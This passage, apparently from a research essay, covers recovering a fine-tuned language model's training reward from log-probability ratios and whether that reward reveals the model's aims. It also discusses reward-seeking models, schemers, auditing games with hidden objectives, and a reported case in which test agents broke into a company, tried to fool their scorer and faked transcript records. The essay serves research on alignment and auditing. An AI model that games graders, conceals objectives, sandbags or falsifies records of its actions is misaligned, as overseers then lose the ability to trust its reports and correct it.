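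Suppose Ziegler and colleagues' two million sampled responses had all been for one prompt. Once a response's probability fell to about one in two million, training would rarely sample it again, so little would push it lower. If the response began at 50%, its log-probability would have fallen by about 14 nats by then, which at β = 0.001 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.014. A response 0.1 worse than the best and another 10 worse would therefore both appear to be about 0.014 worse.

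How much this matters depends on the reward. If a checker gave only 1 or 0, the auditor only needs to tell the two groups of responses apart, and large log-ratios make that easy. With graded scores, the auditor learns which responses were close to the best but very little about the others, so it would be hard to tell, for instance, whether a developer had treated a rude answer as a minor or a serious fault.

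### Several stages of training

Suppose a developer tunes π₀ with reward r₁ and penalty strength β₁, then uses the result, π₁, as the starting point for a second stage with r₂ and β₂. If both stages reach their targets, the final model satisfies

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) exp(r₂/β₂) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each further stage adds another term to the exponent. The log-ratio between the final and original models is therefore the sum of all the terms rᵢ/βᵢ plus a constant for each prompt, and comparing those two models reveals nothing about how the sum divides between stages.

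Suppose the first stage rewards detail, with β₁ = 1, and the second rewards brevity, with β₂ = 0.5. Only A is short:

| Response | Detail, r₁ | Brevity, r₂ | r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ | Original probability | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.617 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.292 | 0.136 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.247 |

An auditor with only the original and final models would find that A and C have equal log-ratios and that B's is lower by 1. They might conclude that the developer was indifferent between A and C, even though one stage strongly favoured C and the other strongly favoured A. Running the stages in the opposite order would give the same final model, and so would a single stage with rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C at β = 1. If the auditor also had the model saved between the stages, they could compute a log-ratio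 for each stage and recover both rewards up to scale and a constant.

The same calculation applies if a developer keeps the same reward but periodically resets the reference model, the model from which the penalty measures distance. Each reset starts a new stage. Five stages at β = 0.1 have the same target as one stage at β = 0.02, so an auditor who used the official β of 0.1 would infer reward differences five times too large.

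A developer might instead start the second stage from π₁ but keep measuring the penalty from π₀. The second target is then π₀(y|x) exp(r₂/β₂), rescaled, which does not depend on r₁. The trained model would probably still show some influence from r₁, since training begins at π₁ and may stop before reaching the target. The amount would depend on the length of the second stage, which an outsider is unlikely to know.

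### Imitation and distillation

Training a model to imitate example answers also adds a term to the log-ratio. If the model learns to match the examples perfectly, this term is the logarithm of a response's probability among the examples divided by its probability under the original model. The term reflects who wrote the examples and how the developer selected them, and isn't a reward divided by β. If both imitation and reward training took place between the two models an auditor compares, the log-ratio mixes their effects.

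Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, makes the problem worse. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on the outputs of one tuned by reinforcement learning, the copy had the same balance of new accuracy and forgetting as the original. So a model can acquire the effects of a reward without any reward in its own training. Its log-ratio is

log [π(student) / π₀(student)] = r/β + log [π₀(teacher) / π₀(student)] + constant

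where r and β come from the teacher's training. Suppose the teacher is the tuned model from the three-response example at β = 1, with probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, and the student started at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. After perfect distillation, the student's log-ratios are −0.11, −0.03 and 0.06. These are the same misleading figures that an auditor got earlier by using the wrong starting model. This time the auditor has the student's true starting model, and needs the teacher's instead.

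Developers can also distil a rescaled model. Combining two models' logits roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single network to match the combined output for a chosen λ. The result behaves approximately like a model tuned at β/λ, although no one ran reinforcement learning with that penalty. An auditor who used the original β would get the order of the rewards right but their scale wrong by a factor of λ.

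### Sampling settings

An observer who has only samples also may not be seeing the model's full distribution. Many systems lower the temperature or use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest.

For one-token responses, sampling both models at a temperature of 0.7 makes the log-ratio 1.43 times too large but otherwise accurate. Sampling only the tuned model at 0.7 also adds 0.43 × log π₀ to the log-ratio, so responses that the starting model already favoured will appear to have extra reward.

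Top-p sampling can do more damage because it removes responses completely. At β = 0.5, the tuned model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. With p = 0.95, the service keeps C and B, whose combined probability is 0.963, and never outputs A. The same cut-off would keep all three responses from the starting model. A would then appear only in the starting model's samples, so a contrastive method would keep lowering its score, although A's true reward is only 1 below B's. If the developer also used a cut-off like this when generating responses for training, the discarded responses never received a score during training.

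The same setting complicates some of Goodfire's results. The tests with medical advice and the reinforcement learning run used p = 0.95. Ordinary sampling then never picks a token just below the cut-off, but a little amplification can lift the token above the cut-off and make it appear quite often. Some of the 300-fold increase in harmful replies may come from this. The hidden-response test sampled from the full distribution, so its 100-fold increase is easier to interpret.

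### Assuming the wrong model of the agent

Someone who applies the formula to a model that didn't follow it is assuming the wrong relationship between reward and behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which mistakes of this kind are harmless, for general decision tasks rather than language models. Under its strict definition, a mistake is harmless if the inferred reward always ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true reward. Under a weaker definition, the two rewards only have to agree about which behaviour is best.

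An observer who assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, as one would for a model tuned with β at zero, has no protection against error in either sense. Of the paper's cases, the closest to the target formula is an observer who assumes that the agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. This observer can be wrong about the size of the bonus without affecting the ranking, which matches the earlier result that an unknown β hides only the reward's scale. No other mistake is harmless in the strict sense.

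They also find a case with looser requirements. If the observer assumes that an action's probability grows exponentially with its long-term value, the inferred best behaviour is correct as long as the agent takes the best actions most often and every other action at least sometimes. Models tuned with a KL penalty don't always meet this condition. In the three-response example at β = 4, the tuned model's most common response was the worst one, because it was also the starting model's most common response.

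Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how large the errors can be, using a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. They can't guarantee an error below 0.5 if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning unrelated. That slightly overstates the difference, since orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart on this scale, but 0.5 is still a large error.

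An auditor who assumes the wrong discount rate for a language model could mistake discounting for a preference about length. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 at the end of every good response and uses a discount rate of 0.999 per token. At the start of the response, that reward is worth 0.90 if the response is 100 tokens long and 0.61 if it is 500. An auditor who assumed no discounting would probably infer that the developer penalised long answers.

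The same result holds for mistakes about how actions lead to new situations. Such mistakes are less of a worry for plain text, where adding a token has a known effect. They could matter for a model that uses search engines or other tools, since an auditor may not know what results those tools returned during training.

In the most pessimistic theorem, Skalse and Abate show that two almost opposite rewards can lead to almost identical behaviour whenever behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, as it does under the target formula. For example, if A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 at β = 1, C's probability rises from 20% to 20.03%. If the signs are reversed, it falls to 19.97%. Even with 600,000 samples, the difference between these two probabilities would be no larger than the typical sampling error, and a tiny flaw in training could reverse it.

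This example is less alarming for an auditor than the theorem suggests, because both rewards are so weak that they hardly affect the model. The distance treats them as opposites only because it ignores scale. Under the formula, an error of 0.5 nats in the difference between two log-ratios changes the inferred reward gap by 0.5β, which could reverse a true gap of 0.1β but would barely affect one of 10β. Large log-ratios are therefore more reliable than small ones if the errors are about the same size for both. The errors may differ, though, since a response that training stopped sampling can have a large negative log-ratio that is still hundreds of nats from its target.

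## Does a recovered reward say what the model is aiming at?

Suppose an auditor has perfectly recovered a coding model's training reward, which is 1 for programs that pass a set of tests and 0 for all others. The model might write passing programs because it aims to solve the user's problem, because it aims to pass tests, or because it has picked up many separate habits that happen to work. The recovered reward is equally consistent with all three explanations, but they predict different behaviour when the tests are wrong or missing.

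A model's aim here is whatever would govern its choices in situations that training didn't cover, whether or not the model is conscious of it. *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar distinction between success metrics and the target states that an agent acts to bring about. It also notes that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions. The training reward then affects the agent only through what it has already learned.

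### Several aims behind the same behaviour

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* classifies possible motives by how they would help a model get through training. Fitness-seekers aim at reward or something close to it, such as influence after deployment. Schemers have some other long-term goal, and score well in training to gain the power to pursue it later. Kludges pursue a collection of things that earned reward in training, such as hard-coding test answers or flattering the user. If one way of behaving earns the most reward in training, a capable enough model of any of these kinds will behave that way, and will cheat whenever cheating earns more reward. After deployment, a schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge would be unlikely to do anything so unfamiliar competently. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking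 plausible also make other kinds of fitness-seeking plausible, so an auditor who ruled out only reward-seeking would still have a lot to worry about.

The same problem arises if the tuned model is a predictor of text, as the Bayesian reading suggests. *Interactions with other approaches*, part of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), considers a model tuned to be helpful. The model might end up predicting what a very helpful AI would write, what an AI pretending to be helpful would write, or just helpful text. All three do well on the training objective.

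A calculation shows why more training of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the starting model assigns a 10% probability to a reply coming from a helpful AI, 1% to it coming from a pretender, and 89% to it coming from some other writer. The imaginary judge has a 95% chance of approving any reply from either AI and a 20% chance of approving any other reply.

| Writer | Before training | After one approval | After ten approvals |
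|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful AI | 10% | 33.6% | 90.9% |
| AI pretending to be helpful | 1% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Someone else | 89% | 63.0% | Almost 0% |

Ten approvals have the same effect as dividing β by ten. They eliminate the other writers, but the helpful AI is still exactly ten times as likely as the pretender, as it was before training. Only replies that the judge would approve from one but not the other can change that ratio. A real network may not represent writers this way. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an open question whether fine-tuning produces a predictor at all, or some sort of agent.

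Some rewards are less ambiguous than others. If a camera image earns 1 when it contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximising the reward is equivalent to conditioning on the image containing a cat. If people score images for beauty, the model could learn about beauty in general, the rater's taste, or how a flatterer would seek the rater's approval. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. This makes it clearer which property is rewarded, but a model that only pretends to aim for that property could still produce outputs that have it.

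### Does training on reward produce a model that seeks reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against assuming that a model trained on a reward aims at that reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, whether or not it represents reward explicitly.

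According to Turner, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations then are probably about rubbish, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button.

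Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce models that aim for it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and didn't produce people who aim to maximise it. He also points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training can't distinguish an agent that seeks reward from one that seeks red objects. This is the identifiability problem again, so we can't assume that the agent seeks red objects either.

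Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Paul Christiano expects training to select for choosing actions because they will be rewarded, since in a system that understands the world well, this will outperform trying to do the task. He thinks incomplete exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched the task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of human feedback, where a model can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will score highest. Steven Byrnes takes a position in between, saying that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. The task and the reward go together in the first few examples, so the agent might come to like either or both. If it mainly likes the task and is smart enough to understand its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change that preference.

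The disagreement partly depends on how the grader's mistakes are distributed. Suppose exploiting mistakes earns an extra reward of 1 on 2% of prompts. A model that just does the task then earns 0.02 less per prompt on average than one that exploits them. If all the mistakes are of one kind, the model can learn a single trick and never needs to consider the grader. If there are hundreds of kinds, a general habit of working out what the grader will reward might be easier to learn than hundreds of tricks. *Physics of RL* formalises the idea that varied training tasks may favour general strategies like this, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to others. Turner acknowledges that a broad curriculum could have this effect, though it would also strengthen the habit of doing the tasks.

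In 2023, he added a note limiting his post to methods such as PPO that learn without planning through a model of the world, so in principle the argument still applies to language models tuned with PPO. But he also wrote in the original post that he had not yet analysed what happens when training begins with a pretrained language model. Such a model may have been trained on a lot of text about graders and rewards before it receives its first reward, which makes the comparison with the robot less convincing.

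### Which prompts could tell the aims apart?

A log-ratio depends only on what the tuned and starting models do on one prompt. If two aims lead to the same probabilities on every prompt an auditor tries, they also lead to the same log-ratios, and measuring these more accurately won't help the auditor tell the aims apart.

A mathematics model might be rewarded for matching an answer key. On an ordinary question, the starting model might give the key's answer 50% of the time and the tuned model 95%, whether the tuned model aims at the truth or at a good grade. The log-ratio is 0.64 in both cases. If the prompt reveals that the key contains an error, the starting model might give the key's wrong answer 10% of the time. A tuned model that aims at the truth might give it 5% of the time, for a log-ratio of −0.69, and one that aims at the grade might give it 90% of the time, for a log-ratio of 2.20.

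Useful prompts are therefore those where the candidate aims would lead to different actions. For a coding model, these might be tasks with faulty tests, or tasks where the user asks for something that would fail the tests. An auditor may see the difference in behaviour without log-ratios, but log-ratios can help show whether fine-tuning caused it. If training included few prompts like these, the log-ratios would mostly reflect how the model generalised rather than the developer's rewards.

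Even a well-chosen conflict leaves some doubt about what the model is aiming at. A model might give the key's answer because it reads the prompt as an instruction to follow the key. A schemer that recognised the test might give the true answer to look trustworthy. The test also depends on the model believing that the grader and the user want different things, which an auditor can't assume.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses the last problem by changing what the model believes. The method fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents that describe the grader's preferences as conflicting with those of users or developers. It then measures how often the model does what each party prefers. The paper applies this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, the checkpoints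 often sided with the grader, and this tendency increased during training.

The same paper tests gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preference was 33% for the unmodified model and 86% for a version deliberately trained to hack its reward. This is a useful check that the test responds to a known difference between models.

These results make it harder to dismiss reward-seeking in language models, but they don't show why a model sides with the grader, since a fitness-seeker and a schemer could both do so. Training on documents can also change behaviour directly. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a model new habits by training it on 40,000 documents that described it as having them. Documents about a grader differ from documents about the model's own behaviour, but some of the shift might come from imitating what the documents treat as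 normal.

### Looking for the reward inside the model

Another approach is to look for what the model learned in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Luke Marks, Amir Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023). They wanted to measure how much the feedback a model had internalised differed from the feedback it was given.

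They tuned three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to write positive continuations of film reviews. The reward was the sum of individual words' sentiment scores, taken from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to 4, so the researchers knew the reward for each word. They took activations from the five layers that tuning had changed most and compressed them with sparse autoencoders.

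To estimate what the model had learned about a word like "great", they compared its activations with those for a neutral word in the same place, as in "That movie was great" and "That movie was okay". They treated a larger distance as stronger feedback, and made it positive for words like "great" and negative for words like "awful". They then trained a linear model, called a probe, to predict these signed distances from the activations, and compared its predictions with the true word scores.

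The rank correlations were 0.093, 0.042 and 0.023. Even with the highest, the probe put two randomly chosen words in the right order only about 55% of the time. That correlation was statistically significant but weak, although the paper calls it high. For "precious", one probe predicted −0.81 when the true score was 2.7. The experiment doesn't show whether the model failed to learn that the word was good or the probe failed to read what the model had learned. The probes did better on words that the tuned models wrote more often, as one would expect if the models had learned little about words they rarely wrote.

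A simpler test gave much better results. The researchers used DPO to make four models either more helpful and harmless or more toxic, then trained probes to classify text as positive or negative feedback. All the probes were at least 99.8% accurate. But the researchers chose the labels themselves and reversed them for the models trained to be toxic. The probes only needed activations that differed between toxic and harmless text, which the starting models probably have too. The researchers would need to train the same probes on the starting models to show that the probes had found something learned in fine-tuning.

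Switching off parts of the network gives more direct evidence. When Marks and colleagues disabled the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to sentiment, the average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. Some of these features affected the behaviour, though not by much.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes in words what a policy has learned. One case study compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B tuned with three popular reward models. All three were meant to capture general preferences in dialogue, but they produced quite different behaviour. The version tuned with the smallest reward model tended to avoid explicit content rather than refuse requests, and was the only one that learned to validate people's feelings. An auditor would find these descriptions easier to interpret than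 a list of scores. But they still describe behaviour, and would be the same whether the model validated feelings to comfort the user or to please a grader.

### Games with a planted objective

An auditing game tests whether auditors can identify a model's hidden aim. The organisers train a model to have a secret objective or behaviour, so they know the right answer, and auditors who don't know it try to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective.

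The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams. In a later game, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because the players remember the answer.

AuditBench, the collection of 56 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, replaces the human teams with an AI agent. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right, so the figures are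 fairly generous:

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many attempts at having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many attempts at having it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many attempts at forcing the first words of its reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing system | 30.9% |
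| Chat, plus changing its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second language model wrote varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Samuel Marks and his colleagues had already used two of the techniques, continuing plain text and writing the user's message.

None of the tools fitted a reward to the model's behaviour or used IRL. Reward inference would also have suited this model poorly, because the researchers taught it the behaviours by imitation and there was no reward to recover. Log-ratios against the original Llama could still have shown what had changed, but only on prompts that brought out the hidden behaviour.

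Finding those prompts seems to be the hard part. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who compared its log-ratios on ordinary requests for feedback might have found nothing. But when the tool had the model write user messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the bias. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations.

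The tools helped less with the harder models. For those trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. For the easiest group, the average was 51.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour instilled by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges gradually in ordinary training.

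Access to a model's internals sometimes helped. One model opposed AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight when a sparse autoencoder was added, but in 15 with the best black-box tools. Another model hard-coded answers to tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent didn't form the right hypothesis from this clue and still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Beigi and colleagues' detector for reward hacking avoids this problem only by starting with already labelled examples of hacking.

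A successful audit in this benchmark also identifies a behaviour, which may not amount to an aim. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one model as secretly wanting users to become attached to it. The agent can discover that the model steers conversations towards attachment, but it would take further tests to find out whether the model would pursue attachment in new ways or has only learned to imitate a style of conversation.

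### Inferring motives from written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators another source of evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing answer keys. METR based this on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning.

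The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes they were supposed to capture, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve legitimately. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to fool it and to alter the transcripts. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Someone who fitted a reward to the agents' actions without knowing about this false belief might have concluded that they valued concealment for its own sake.

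A model's written reasoning may not be a complete or accurate account of why it acts. METR also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what the agents had done. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Its conclusion covers only what the agents were trying to do that week, and they might pursue something else in a task without a scorer.
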